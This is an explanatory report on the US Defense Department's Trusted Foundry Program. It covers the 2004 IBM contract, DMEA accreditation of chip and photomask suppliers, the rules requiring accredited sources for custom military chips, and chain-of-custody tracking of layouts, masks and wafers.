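# The US Trusted Foundry Program: how the Pentagon accredits makers of photomasks and chips

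## Photomasks, military chips and the 2004 contract with IBM

The Trusted Foundry Program is the arrangement through which the US Department of Defense buys custom chips for weapons, satellites and secure communications from companies that it has vetted. A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is one designed or adapted for a single use. The program began in 2004 with one contract, with IBM, and from 2006 it grew into a wider scheme of accredited suppliers. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in California, runs it today and accredits companies for each stage of the work: design, mask making, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing. Pentagon rules, which DMEA cites in the Trusted Access Program Office's *Trusted Supplier Program*, oblige the weapons programs they cover to use an accredited supplier for any chip made specially for military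 use. (The department now also goes by the name Department of War.)

Accredited work includes making and handling photomasks, the patterned plates that light shines through to print a chip. The program is therefore relevant to a newer proposal for an international photomask registry, which would record every mask made so that inspectors could compare the record with what factories produce.

### From design to chip

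To design a custom chip, engineers decide what it must do, express that as logic circuits, and use software to lay the circuits out as shapes, the outlines of transistors and wires in stacked layers. They follow a process design kit, a package of rules and models describing what a particular factory's machines can make. The result is a layout file in one of two standard formats, GDSII or OASIS. The Pentagon's Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) contracts on behalf of government users with foundries, factories that make wafers to other organisations' designs. Under TAPO's procedure, *Foundry Flow*, the customer is responsible for all the design work and the foundry takes over when it receives the layout file.

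Mask data parsing then converts the layout into files that drive a mask-writing machine. The machine draws the pattern of a single layer onto a coated glass plate called a photomask, mask or reticle. A chip needs dozens of photomasks, according to *Multi-Project Wafer*, an entry in the online reference work WikiChip. Together they make up the mask set.

The foundry coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive film. It then shines light through the first mask, repeating the image across the wafer to print many copies of the same layer. Chemical steps then remove or add material along the printed lines. The foundry repeats the cycle with each new mask, aligned to the previous one, until the circuits are complete. The wafer is then cut into dies (the individual chips), and each die is mounted in a protective package with electrical contacts and tested.

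Anyone with the mask set and a suitable factory can make the chip without circuit diagrams or help from the designers, because the masks carry every shape that the light will print. But a mask set fits only one manufacturing process, with its own order of layers, materials and machine settings, and is useless to a factory that runs a different one.

Masks are a point of attack because a change to one mask, or to the data behind it, reappears in every chip printed from it. The Defense Science Board is a committee of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense. In *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), one of its task forces judged that design data and mask-making data offered the best opportunities for inserting subversive circuits. It considered the later factory steps less attractive for that purpose, although someone who secretly altered the process there could still make chips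 fail early.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The task force described a trustworthy chip supply in terms of three aims that have stayed with the program since.

Confidentiality means preventing secrets from leaking. It fails if, for example, a technician at a mask shop copies the layout of a cipher chip and an enemy uses the copy to learn how the encryption works.

Integrity means preventing alterations. The task force illustrated this with a case from the early 1980s, when Soviet agents intercepted typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and modified them to secretly obtain a copy of every document typed on them. The equivalent in a chip might be a kill switch, a backdoor or a hidden means of capturing data, all of which Glum lists in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*. A simpler alteration, such as drawing wires slightly too close together, may be enough to shorten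 a chip's life.

Availability means being able to get a part when it is needed. In September 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake shut every factory in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry. The plants restarted within weeks. The task force thought that if the damage had been serious, buyers worldwide would have competed for the remaining capacity for years, and the Pentagon would have had little leverage among them.

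Measures that serve one aim can work against another. Sending all secret work to a single guarded factory protects confidentiality and integrity, but leaves the buyer without a supplier if the factory closes. Custom chips also carry a risk that commercial chips partly avoid. A saboteur has trouble picking a target when nobody knows which commercial parts will end up in a missile, but can easily recognize a chip built to order for the military.

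### Why the market could not supply the Pentagon

The Pentagon and NASA were almost the only buyers of integrated circuits in the first four years of production, according to American Affairs. The military share of the market had fallen to about 7 percent by the 1970s and to 1 to 2 percent by 2004. The Defense Science Board reached the 2004 figure by comparing a very rough estimate of $3.6 billion in defense demand with worldwide sales of $214 billion. Custom chips accounted for perhaps $300 million to $400 million of the defense total, and the board's task force suspected that even this was too high.

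Small orders are a problem because much of a chip's cost comes before the first wafer is made. In 2005 a mask set for the most advanced process then in production, with features of 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre), cost more than $1 million. A $1 million mask set adds ten cents to the cost of each chip if it is spread over ten million phones, but $1,000 if it is spread over a thousand radar sets. The factory cost about $3 billion, which its owner recovered by making a few products in large volumes. Commercial foundries subsidised customers' prototypes in the hope of volume orders later, but a military customer that might only ever need a few wafers could not offer them that prospect.

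The armed forces also keep weapons in service for decades, while commercial chip makers move quickly to the next technology and drop the old one. Mak (2015) made this point to a House subcommittee in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The Defense Science Board reported a preliminary Pentagon survey of contractors, which found that custom chips in the F-22 fighter, the Apache helicopter, the M-1 tank and other systems generally had features no smaller than 0.9 microns. That was 1980s technology, ten times coarser than the leading edge in 2005. So the Pentagon needed the newest processes for research and some secret systems, and also needed someone to keep making parts that the industry had abandoned.

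The location of factories made both needs harder to meet. Taiwan held about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity, and China, a newcomer with 8 percent, was growing fast. Of the 59 factories expected to be processing the new 300-millimetre wafers by the end of 2005, 16 were in the United States, and most of those made only memory or microprocessors. The task force found one that was certainly open to trusted military work and at most two others that might be. Mask making was also moving abroad. Cheap labour explained little of this. The task force quoted a study in which the American industry's own association estimated that manufacturing cost only 10 percent less in China than in the United States, and attributed the shift to tax holidays and other government policies. The Pentagon did not control such decisions. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works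 for the department, likewise says in discussing supply disruptions generally that commercial investment is largely outside the department's control.

For a time the government had avoided the problem by making its most secret chips itself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, opened the Special Processing Laboratory at Fort Meade, Maryland, around 1990, according to I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted*. The plant made both wafers and masks. By 2005 it had fallen behind, and the Department of Defense's budget request, *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005), put the cost of the first upgrade at $1.7 billion, an amount "beyond NSA's means". GAO's *Defense Microelectronics* (2005) reported that the plant was due to close in 2006 and that a commercial supplier would take over its classified circuits. Meanwhile, DMEA was buying production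 lines that companies had abandoned and reverse-engineering discontinued parts. Neither agency could supply new, advanced chips for the armed forces as a whole.

### The contract with IBM

On 10 October 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a memorandum calling for a trusted integrated circuit strategy. Its five goals were to identify facilities, identify products, find near-term solutions, pursue research, and keep the commercial industry healthy. On 27 January 2004 Michael Wynne, then the acting under secretary in charge of acquisition, officially defined trust as the confidence that the government can keep systems secure by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind their critical components, from design through manufacture to distribution. The Trusted Access Program Office had this definition on its website in 2008 and still uses it.

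That definition does not require anyone to examine a chip, because experts then believed that inspection could not establish trust. "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication," the Defense Science Board's task force wrote, and it held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could be relied on to find a hidden change. Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, had explained the difficulty to the task force in June 2004. Checking a chip by feeding it signals is probably a problem like the travelling salesman's, in which the number of possible routes grows too fast for any computer to check them all. Checking it by imaging would mean resolving features a few nanometres across through the package and the upper layers of the chip. If a finished chip cannot be shown to be unaltered, the remaining option is to control who makes it and how.

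IBM was the only American-owned company that could meet the need at the leading edge, according to Mak, and the NSA negotiated a contract with it without competition. The program was a joint effort of the Pentagon and the NSA, and the NSA set up TAPO to manage the contract. TAPO existed by 20 May 2004, when its chief, Chuck Varney, briefed the Defense Science Board's task force. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) therefore cannot be right that the office was founded in 2006 as a result of the board's report. By 2016 the Pentagon planned to move the office's duties from the NSA to DMEA, which now has them.

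The contract was "take or pay". The government paid in advance for a fixed amount of IBM's capacity each year, and lost whatever it had not used by the year's end. Within that amount TAPO could trade between three kinds of purchase:

- prototype runs, each consisting of a mask set and half a lot of wafers on an accelerated schedule;
- production runs;
- licences for ready-made circuit blocks that designers could drop into their own chips.

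Finer processes cost more, and prices usually fell each year as a process aged. IBM expected to keep a typical process running for ten years and promised two years' notice before retiring one, so that every program that had used it could place a last order. IBM staff who handled classified orders needed clearances up to Secret, and more automated plants needed fewer cleared staff. Part of the 2005 funding paid for secure communications equipment and alterations at IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, and the 2006 plan included the same for East Fishkill, New York.

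The foundry appealed to military program offices because they could use it at no charge, at least while the prepaid funds lasted. Other government agencies could use it with their own money, and contractors doing their own research could use it if they found a government sponsor. The Pentagon's performance measure required only that delivered parts meet IBM's standard commercial requirements, and IBM would replace damaged or misprocessed parts free of charge. The department set no measure for leaks or tampering.

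The contract ran for a year at a time, with ten one-year options reaching to fiscal year 2013. The department's budget papers contain no total price for it. In the Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006), planned spending on the program for fiscal years 2005 to 2011 comes to about $270 million from the Pentagon and $278 million from the NSA, or roughly $549 million in total. That money also had to cover work beyond the IBM contract, such as finding more suppliers. The Pentagon's actual share was $39.5 million in 2009, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), and $53.0 million in 2010, according to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011). About $43 million had been planned for each of those years. The seven-year plan came to about a third of the estimated cost of updating the NSA's own plant,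 and that estimate covered only the initial upgrade.

### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The task force reported in February 2005, after the contract had begun. It called the program a good start and a temporary measure. It thought the Pentagon had a solution for its immediate needs but "no overall vision" of its future ones, and dealt with each shortage as it came up. It did not think trusted foundries were a realistic way to supply custom chips in the long run, because they did not address the cost of making chips in small quantities.

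It also noticed a gap in the program's coverage. Design and mask making carried very high risk because both give people direct access to the design database, but the task force showed the program as meant to protect only the fabrication steps under the foundry's control. Design and mask making were not entirely outside the program, since a prototype run came with its mask set and design and mask data travelled to the foundry over secure lines. Mask makers were later accredited in their own right.

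The task force recommended that every ASIC in a mission-critical subsystem, classified or unclassified, come from a trusted foundry, with waivers only for compelling reasons. Of its nine recommendations, this one affected chip buyers most directly. The task force attached a draft contract clause that exempted ready-made commercial parts, purely analog devices and field-programmable gate arrays, which are standard chips that the user configures after buying them. It also wanted one office in charge of the Pentagon's chip supply, with a yearly forecast of needs five and ten years ahead, and a count of the chips that required trusted sources. Nobody knew that number because the Pentagon seldom buys chips itself; designers of subsystems choose them, and even the main contractors often have little idea where they come from. The task force could say only that the department generated at least 50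 or 60 new critical types a year.

It asked for a joint program with industry to make small production runs affordable, citing the steel mini-mills that had revived specialty steelmaking in the United States after the big mills had squeezed it out. The remaining recommendations covered trade and tax policy, university research, export controls on chip-making equipment, programmable chips, radiation-resistant parts and defences against tampering.

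One task force member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented in part. He agreed on chip security, the trusted foundry and purchasing reform, but objected to spending defense money on "this healthy, robust and very profitable industry". He wanted to put each proposal through a cost-benefit test based on the Pentagon's own mission, and he thought the task force's evidence did not support the broader subsidies. His objection has some merit. The report identifies specific weaknesses in inspection and supply that support controlling how military chips are made, but it relies on forecasts when it argues for reviving an entire industry.

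Later events supported the warning about a stopgap. Ten years later, shortly after IBM sold its chip factories, Mak told Congress that the department's strategy had addressed integrity and confidentiality but never the risk of relying on one source. In the 2020s, a Defense Science Board task force was still urging the Pentagon to adopt a microelectronics strategy.

### Buying a few wafers at a time

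The services that the IBM contract paid for are still available in much the same form. The Trusted Access Program Office now buys them in three sizes from GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's factories, under a contract with yearly options to 2033.

The cheapest option is the shared run, or multi-project wafer, in which several customers' designs sit side by side on one mask set and the customers split the cost of masks and wafers. Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory with its own chip plant, offers the same kind of run for radiation-resistant chips, and its *Multi-Project Wafer Program* (2021) recommends it for low quantities. Each TAPO customer on a shared run typically receives loose dies that have not been functionally tested. Because customers can share a mask set, anyone tracking masks cannot assume that each set corresponds to a single chip or a single owner.

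The Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Foundry Prototype Runs* requires every design to go through a foundry prototype run before production. In a dedicated run, one customer buys the entire area of the mask for a small number of wafers and pays the full cost. An earlier version of the rules, *Dedicated Prototype Runs* from 2016, was more specific, stating that the foundry built the masks and guaranteed at least two wafers for that payment.

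Production begins after the customer has tested the prototype and declared it a success. *Foundry Production Runs*, from the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), specifies that the prototype mask set also prints the production parts, which saves the cost of a second set. The masks must stay safe and unaltered between the two stages, because a flaw or hidden change in them would carry over into every production chip. Customers supply a forecast of at least twelve months, which TAPO combines with the others and updates for the foundry monthly. Delivery typically takes three to five months; in 2016, TAPO's *Dedicated Production Runs* gave a figure of three.

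Customers order packaging and testing separately, and both are available for classified work. The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) also still licenses ready-made circuit blocks, but it has no process for certifying them and leaves the checking to customers. It acknowledges that this worries some users. TAPO and GlobalFoundries have instead insisted that vendors disclose the full design of each block, so that a concerned customer can search it for unwanted functions before it goes into a layout file.

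## 2006 to 2012: how suppliers are accredited

The 2004 contract gave the Pentagon access to one company's factories, but the Pentagon's new rules called for trusted sources of custom chips in general. The 2003 strategy had called for near-term solutions that "maximize competitive opportunities while preserving domestic capability", according to the Department of Defense's report to Congress, *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014). Three memorandums followed on 27 January 2004. One gave interim guidance on custom chips, one encouraged industry to take part, and one expanded the program. The interim guidance started work on a policy for the Pentagon's most important systems, known as Mission Assurance Category I. Those systems were to "employ only trusted foundry service(s)" for their custom chips, according to the Defense Acquisition University's web page *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation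 Program* (2011).

IBM could not meet that demand alone. Some weapons need chips that resist radiation, chips made from materials other than silicon, or old designs that a leading-edge factory no longer has the machines to make. Fabrication is also only one stage of the work, and the Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that design and mask making carried very high risk. So the Pentagon, acting through TAPO, named DMEA as its accrediting authority, and DMEA began to examine other companies.

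Under the IBM contract, the government bought capacity in advance, whereas a company that wants accreditation pays for its own security and receives a place on a list. In return, according to the Trusted Access Program Office, a trusted source must keep a documented chain of custody for its chips, prevent tampering, guard against reverse engineering and ensure that there is no reasonable threat of disruption to supply.

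### Nine services

DMEA accredits suppliers for nine services: design, aggregation, brokerage, mask data parsing, mask manufacturing, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and testing. Post-processing is work on a finished wafer before packaging, such as adding the small solder bumps that connect a die to its package.

An aggregator organises shared runs, in which several customers split a mask set. A broker takes a customer's order and arranges every stage from design to delivery. A diagram in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) shows that a buyer can either go to one accredited broker or engage an accredited supplier for each stage. Chesebrough works for the contractor that promotes the program on DMEA's behalf, so his slides are a better guide to how the program is organised than to how well it works.

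A company can be accredited as a broker without owning a factory. After IBM sold its chip plants, it kept an accreditation at East Fishkill for brokerage alone. In 2016, the MOSIS service at the University of Southern California was accredited for brokerage and aggregation but not as a foundry.

Each accreditation covers only named services at one site, and many suppliers also run an ordinary commercial line. Customers have to ask for the protected handling, called the trusted flow, or they may get an ordinary commercial chip from an accredited company. In 2014 the Department of Defense advised programs to write the trusted flow into their contracts. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, told buyers to request it explicitly at every stage.

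### From application to certificate

The Trusted Access Program Office's website has a chart of the accreditation process. The Pentagon's instructions, a DMEA certificate and several briefings show what individual stages involve, with much more detail on security clearances than on DMEA's own examination.

**Application and sponsorship.** An applicant needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may hold classified information at a given site. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants these clearances, but a company cannot request its own. A sponsor must submit the request, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by a DCSA official. The usual reason for sponsorship is a classified contract. Chip companies have a second route, because DCSA also grants clearances that the Defense Microelectronics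 Activity (DMEA) requests for accreditation.

In 2014 DMEA was sponsoring companies through cooperative research and development agreements, contracts under which a government laboratory and a company work together without the laboratory buying anything. The agreements also let DMEA acquire a supplier's designs and production processes, so that it could have parts made on demand after the supplier dropped a product line, instead of buying a lifetime's stock before production ended.

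**Clearances and foreign ownership.** DCSA clears both the site and the people who need access. This is the most public stage of the process because DCSA applies the same procedure to other defense contractors and publishes guidance on it, including the *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2020). The company discloses its foreign interests on a form, the SF 328. DCSA uses the form to judge foreign ownership, control or influence, which means whether someone abroad could direct the company's decisions or gain access to its secrets.

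Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a supplier. GlobalFoundries, which the National Academies describe as foreign-owned, held accreditations for both former IBM plants by January 2016.

**Security and quality plans.** Chesebrough (2024), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, outlined what DMEA requires beyond clearances:

- a quality management system;
- a configuration management system, which controls the version of each design, recipe or document in use;
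- process controls;
- a chain-of-custody plan, with procedures and records to support it;
- internal and external audits.

These requirements apply to the organisation and how it works. They follow from the Pentagon's 2004 definition of trust. The outline does not include opening a sample of chips to look for alterations.

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) sets the accreditation criteria, examines applicants and decides whether to accredit them. The Pentagon's July 2014 list of accredited foundries includes DMEA's own plant in McClellan, California, so the agency is accredited under criteria it sets itself. The instruction that gives DMEA these powers requires it to coordinate with the Defense Department's chief information officer and the heads of the armed services and agencies, but does not provide for an outside assessor.

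The briefings and instructions contain no scoring method, pass mark or count of refusals, so outsiders can see which companies passed but cannot judge how hard it was to pass.

A successful applicant receives a certificate. DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), the certificate issued to BAE Systems Electronic Systems, lists five services: design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing. It does not cover mask making or foundry work, so the company would have to buy those elsewhere to make a fully trusted chip.

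DMEA must review every accreditation each year. The BAE certificate took effect on 27 January 2018 and was due for renewal two years later.

The same instruction has no procedure for suspending or withdrawing an accreditation. The cases on record concern changes of ownership. IBM announced in late 2014 that it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries. The sale voided the facility clearances at both IBM sites and broke the trusted supply chain, according to an Air Force official's summary for the National Academies. A chip plant in Minnesota won accreditation in 2010 and had to win it again in 2017, when SkyWater was founded to run it, according to Defense and Munitions. Neither case involved a security failure, and both suggest that accreditation does not pass to a new owner with the building. The IBM case also exposes a weakness in the promise of undisrupted supply, because DMEA's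 power to check how a company handles chips does not let it stop the company from selling its factory.

### Category 1A and Category 1B

DMEA grades each service separately. BAE's certificate gives all five of its services Category 1A. It defines that grade as one that "meets Mission Assurance Category 1", as set out in the Pentagon's Instruction 8500.2. Mission assurance categories rank systems by how much the armed forces depend on them, and so by how much integrity and availability they need, with Category 1 the highest.

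The letter in the category appears to show whether a supplier may do classified work. A supplier in Category 1A may handle classified and unclassified chips. DMEA has used Category 1B for a manufacturing process that it approved for unclassified work only. The certificate does not define any other grade, though suppliers' announcements call 1A the highest, and factories advertise it. The chip maker onsemi announced Category 1A accreditation for its East Fishkill plant in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

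A grade defined this way depends on a scale that the Pentagon can change. The main rule on trusted suppliers referred to mission assurance categories in 2012, but by 2024 it used a different ranking of systems instead.

### Brokers that use unaccredited factories

In 2016, Jazz Semiconductor Trusted Foundry, in Newport Beach, California, had DMEA accreditation as a broker but not as a foundry. It offered military customers many manufacturing processes through a captive foundry, a factory that belonged to the same business but had no accreditation of its own.

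In October 2015 DMEA recognised two versions of this arrangement. Under Category 1B, Jazz could use the captive factory for unclassified chips. Under Category 1A, it had to use split manufacturing, in which different sites make different layers of the same chip.

Split manufacturing divides the production of a chip between two factories. Chips are built from the bottom up, with the transistors below the wires that connect them. The first factory makes the lower layers and ships the unfinished wafers to the second, which adds the rest of the wiring. The first factory lacks the masks for some of the connections, so its staff see millions of transistors without knowing what circuit they will form. This makes the design harder to steal. It also makes precise sabotage harder, because someone who wants to add a backdoor to a cipher circuit must first work out which transistors belong to it.

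The drawbacks of split manufacturing are that the second factory must align its layers precisely with those of the first, and that each factory can blame the other when a chip fails. The first factory can also still stop deliveries, or weaken transistors at random so that chips wear out early. The method therefore protects confidentiality best, protects integrity only partly and does not protect availability.

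By August 2016 DMEA no longer listed the split flow among Jazz's processes, and only the unclassified arrangement remained. As Jazz's entry shows, an accredited broker may send wafers to a factory that DMEA has not accredited, so a buyer who wants every stage done at an accredited site needs to ask the broker where each one happens.

### When the Pentagon must use an accredited supplier

For the program's first eight years, the requirement to use trusted suppliers came mainly from memorandums and interim guidance. The Department of Defense made it a standing rule on 5 November 2012 in Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*. The instruction is meant to reduce the risk that foreign intelligence services, terrorists or others will sabotage or subvert critical parts of a weapon or information system.

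The rule applies when two conditions hold. The first concerns the system. In 2012 it had to be one of the following:

- a national security system, a legal term that covers intelligence, code making, military command and weapons;
- a system in Mission Assurance Category I;
- another information system that a senior acquisition or information official had declared critical to a military or intelligence mission.

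The second condition is that the chip must be custom-designed, custom-made or tailored for a specific military use. If both conditions hold, the buyer must obtain "integrated circuit-related products and services" from a supplier accredited by DMEA. The inclusion of services makes the rule broader than the 2004 guidance, which dealt with fabrication. Mask making is one of the services DMEA accredits, so the rule also covers the masks for these chips.

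The 2012 rule contained no exceptions, but the Pentagon allowed some in practice. In its 2014 report, it acknowledged that older programs might already contain custom chips from unaccredited sources, and that having accredited suppliers remake them could cost too much or take too long. A program that could not arrange trusted services had to choose other protective measures.

The 2012 text required an accredited supplier but did not mention the trusted flow. Read literally, a program could have complied by buying from the supplier's commercial line. A later version, which Chesebrough quoted in 2023, ruled this out by requiring a trusted supplier "using trusted processes". The Trusted Access Program Office's website still quotes the earlier wording.

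The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), the current version of the rule, took effect on 16 February 2024. It covers any system that ranks high for at least one of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a system with no secrets in it qualifies if the armed forces cannot do without it. It also names nuclear weapons and their command systems, missile defense, protected satellite communications and several other missions, and it expressly includes spare parts.

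The instruction also allows an exception. When no trusted supplier is available, the head of the military department or agency concerned may approve another source after considering the risks. Under the practice described in 2014, the program made this decision rather than a senior official. The instruction does not require anyone to count these approvals or report them to Congress, so it is hard to know how often the Pentagon makes such exceptions. A separate instruction, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), repeats the duty to use accredited suppliers "when available".

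Neither version binds contractors directly because, as Chesebrough told an audience of engineers, Pentagon policy applies to Pentagon organisations. A program office has to turn the policy into contract terms, and the main contractor then passes those terms down to the subsystem designers who choose the chips.

Most early evidence of compliance is paperwork. Each major program writes a protection plan that identifies its critical components and the threats to them. The Pentagon's acquisition chief approved four such plans in fiscal year 2010, seven in 2011, five in 2012 and 18 in 2013, the first year after the instruction. By July 2014 the Defense Intelligence Agency had completed more than 1,678 assessments of threats from suppliers. These numbers show that programs had begun to look for risky parts. The 2014 report does not give the number of custom chips that came from accredited suppliers,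 which would measure compliance directly.

### Off-the-shelf chips

Most chips in American weapons fall outside the rule because they are not custom chips. According to the Pentagon's 2014 report, custom chips made up less than 2 percent of the microcircuits it acquired. A conference presentation by the Department of Defense (2014) gave a figure of about 10 percent, but only of chips that contain logic, which leaves out many simple parts.

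The Pentagon had other measures for three groups of chips that the rule does not reach, or reaches only in part.

Ordinary commercial chips are the largest group, and programs could not get the vast majority of them from an accredited source. The Pentagon recommended buying them from the original manufacturer or its authorised distributors, which it called a less reliable but viable protection. The instruction does require programs to manage the risk once a supplier can tell that a part is for military use. Until then, anonymity gives some protection.

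Military off-the-shelf chips are catalogue products built for harsh conditions, such as radiation in space. Buying them anonymously offers little protection, because anyone can guess who the customer is. The Pentagon advised programs to buy them from suppliers that the government had evaluated. These were either DMEA's accredited companies or companies on separate lists kept by the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the armed forces. Those lists deal with quality and counterfeits, and a company can appear on them without passing DMEA's examination.

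Field-programmable gate arrays are the hardest group to classify. These chips leave the factory as commercial products, but each does the job of a custom chip once an engineer has loaded a military design into it. In 2014 the Pentagon reported that companies were making them overseas. For the interim, it advised using cleared staff and sites to program the chips and mount them on circuit boards. The NSA and DMEA had begun studying the chips' weaknesses together in 2013, and DMEA had separately looked at whether a major vendor and an American foundry could produce a trusted family of them.

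In 2014, the Pentagon told Congress that standard military tests could catch damaged packages and crude counterfeits but still could not detect deliberately hidden flaws. It said advanced methods could sometimes find such flaws but took a lot of time, skill and equipment.

Accreditation protects a small and unusually sensitive share of the Pentagon's chip supply. These chips are the easiest to target, which is a reason to protect them first. But an enemy who finds accredited suppliers too difficult to compromise can target a programmable or commercial part in the same weapon instead.

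### From 49 suppliers to 83

The number of accredited suppliers grew quickly at first and then slowly. An early, undated page on the Trusted Foundry Program's website gives the number as 49. Later counts are as follows:

| Date | Accredited suppliers | Of which foundries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 62 | 17 | Department of Defense |
| 2015 | 72 | 22 | National Academies |
| March 2016 | 71 | not given | National Academies |
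| September 2022 | 80 | not given | Chesebrough |
| September 2023 | 83 | 16 | Chesebrough |

The total had reached 78 by October 2016 and rose by only five, to 83, in the next seven years. Chen and Shen also reported 83 in *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms; Taiwan chipmakers seek indirect orders*.

DMEA counts sites rather than firms, so a company with several sites appears several times among the 83. Chesebrough's breakdown for 2023 gives 51 companies, four government organisations and three universities, 58 organisations in all.

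The number of accredited foundries fell from 22 in 2015 to 16 in 2023, even as the total number of accredited suppliers rose. Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official, told Congress in 2015 that the 22 could provide "full-service trusted foundry capabilities", but that overstated what many of them did. In January 2016, seven of the 22 had no accreditation for any other service, and some offered only a handful of specialised processes. Only two sites on the whole list were accredited to make masks.

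Two of the suppliers accredited in January 2016 were outside the United States. IBM's plant in Bromont, Quebec, did post-processing and packaging. Silanna Semiconductor, at Sydney Olympic Park in Australia, designed chips, made wafers and did post-processing. The July 2014 list included Silanna among its 17 foundries but did not include Bromont. Both were still accredited in October 2017.

Their presence is surprising because the program relies on American security clearances, and a company normally has to be organised and located in the United States or its territories to hold a facility clearance. DMEA presumably accepted clearances from the Canadian and Australian governments, both close intelligence partners of the United States, but the 2014 report lists the Sydney site without explaining how it qualified.

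## How design data, masks and wafers are tracked in a trusted order

An accredited supplier must apply its chain-of-custody plan to every trusted order. It must account for the layout file, the masks made from it and the wafers printed with those masks. Chesebrough described the chain of custody as documents covering the acquisition, transfer, handling and disposition of materials and components, supported by logs of material and staff and by "line-of-sight monitoring".

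DMEA does not list the steps on its website, but most of them are clear from GlobalFoundries' description of its ordinary production, the federal rules on classified material and the terms DMEA set for foundries in 2023. These documents cover classified papers in detail but masks only briefly, and they leave some basic questions open, including who owns a mask and when it must be destroyed.

### The customer has to ask for the trusted flow

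A program office that needs a radar chip with a design classified Secret orders it through TAPO. GlobalFoundries can make the chip in a commercial, export-controlled or trusted flow, all of which may use the same machines. In 2023, a panel of 27 experts led by the Air Force's chief scientist reviewed chip security and concluded that protecting classified work is a matter of handling data and does not need a separate production line (Coleman, 2023, *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*). The trusted flow therefore consists of controls added to ordinary production, mainly limits on access, supervision and record-keeping. Nobody has established what these controls cost. The panel heard estimates from $200 million to $5 billion for adding them to a commercial process, and considered none credible without further analysis.

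The customer has to ask for these controls before work starts, because the factory cannot supervise or log work it has already done. The customer also needs the order and the custody records to prove which flow the chip went through, because an invoice from an accredited company does not show this.

A single unaccredited step breaks the chain for a similar reason. Suppose accredited sites design, print, package and test the radar chip, but an ordinary mask shop makes the masks. Someone there could copy the layout or alter a shape. If a shape were altered, the foundry would guard the altered masks and print the change on every wafer. Its records would be accurate, but they would start after the alteration. The program can no longer use its records to rule out tampering when there is such a gap, although the gap is not evidence that tampering occurred. It relies on the records because it does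 not expect to find a hidden change in the finished chip.

Tracking can easily go wrong with masks, because a foundry may use different mask makers for different customers. *GF Foundry 101* (Muldavin, 2022), a talk on behalf of GlobalFoundries, listed a domestic partnership for making masks alongside a global supply for commercial work. The Defense Microelectronics Activity addressed the problem in *Trusted Foundry Access III*, its advance notice of a ten-year foundry contract. The foundry could make trusted masks or buy them, but either way they had to come from an accredited supplier "in a Trusted flow", for work up to Secret. The foundry also had to be able to obtain masks in compliance with export controls.

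An order can also leave the trusted flow near the end, because customers request testing and packaging separately. In 2016, according to the Trusted Access Program Office, GlobalFoundries could refuse to quote for testing if it could not meet the requirements. A customer who forgot either request, or was refused, had to find another accredited supplier to keep the order in the trusted flow.

### Classified, export-controlled and other unclassified orders

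Trusted chips can be classified or unclassified, and DMEA offers the same chain of custody for both. The Trusted Access Program Office considers the trusted flow adequate for protecting "critical program information", which has its own Pentagon rule. The legal duties still depend on what the design contains.

| | Classified, up to Secret | Export-controlled | Other unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
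| Main source of the rules | Federal industrial security rules and the contract | Arms and export regulations | The contract |
| Who may have access | Cleared people who need it for the work | US persons, unless the government licenses others | Anyone the supplier and the contract allow |
| Where the masks come from | Accredited maker, in a trusted flow | Maker that complies with the export rules | Any maker the contract allows |

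An order in either of the last two columns may still have to go through the trusted flow if the chip is custom-made for a weapon that the Pentagon's rule covers. An accredited maker must then supply the chip's masks as well.

Under *Classification*, a section of the federal industrial security rules (32 CFR Part 117), the government gives a contractor doing classified work a specification that identifies the classified elements of the job. Employees who put classified information into a new form must carry over its markings. A mask made from a Secret layout is a new form of the same information, so the rule appears to make the mask Secret too, at least if it shows any of the classified elements.

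Secret is the middle of three classification levels, between Confidential and Top Secret. DMEA limits trusted masks to Secret or below, so the strictest accounting rules, which begin at Top Secret, don't apply to them.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports of commercial technology, including goods with possible military uses. Both restrict access by nationality and residence. A permanent resident with no security clearance could work on an export-controlled mask but not on a classified one. Coleman's panel noted that a classified flow exceeds ITAR security requirements, but that the manufacturer still needs its own export compliance office to manage the other requirements.

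The government controls some unclassified information because it is sensitive. Under *Safeguarding classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the industrial security rules do not cover this information, and contractors must follow whatever their contract requires. Custody of an unclassified trusted chip therefore depends on the contract and on the plan that DMEA approved when it accredited the supplier. Chesebrough did not describe what that plan contains.

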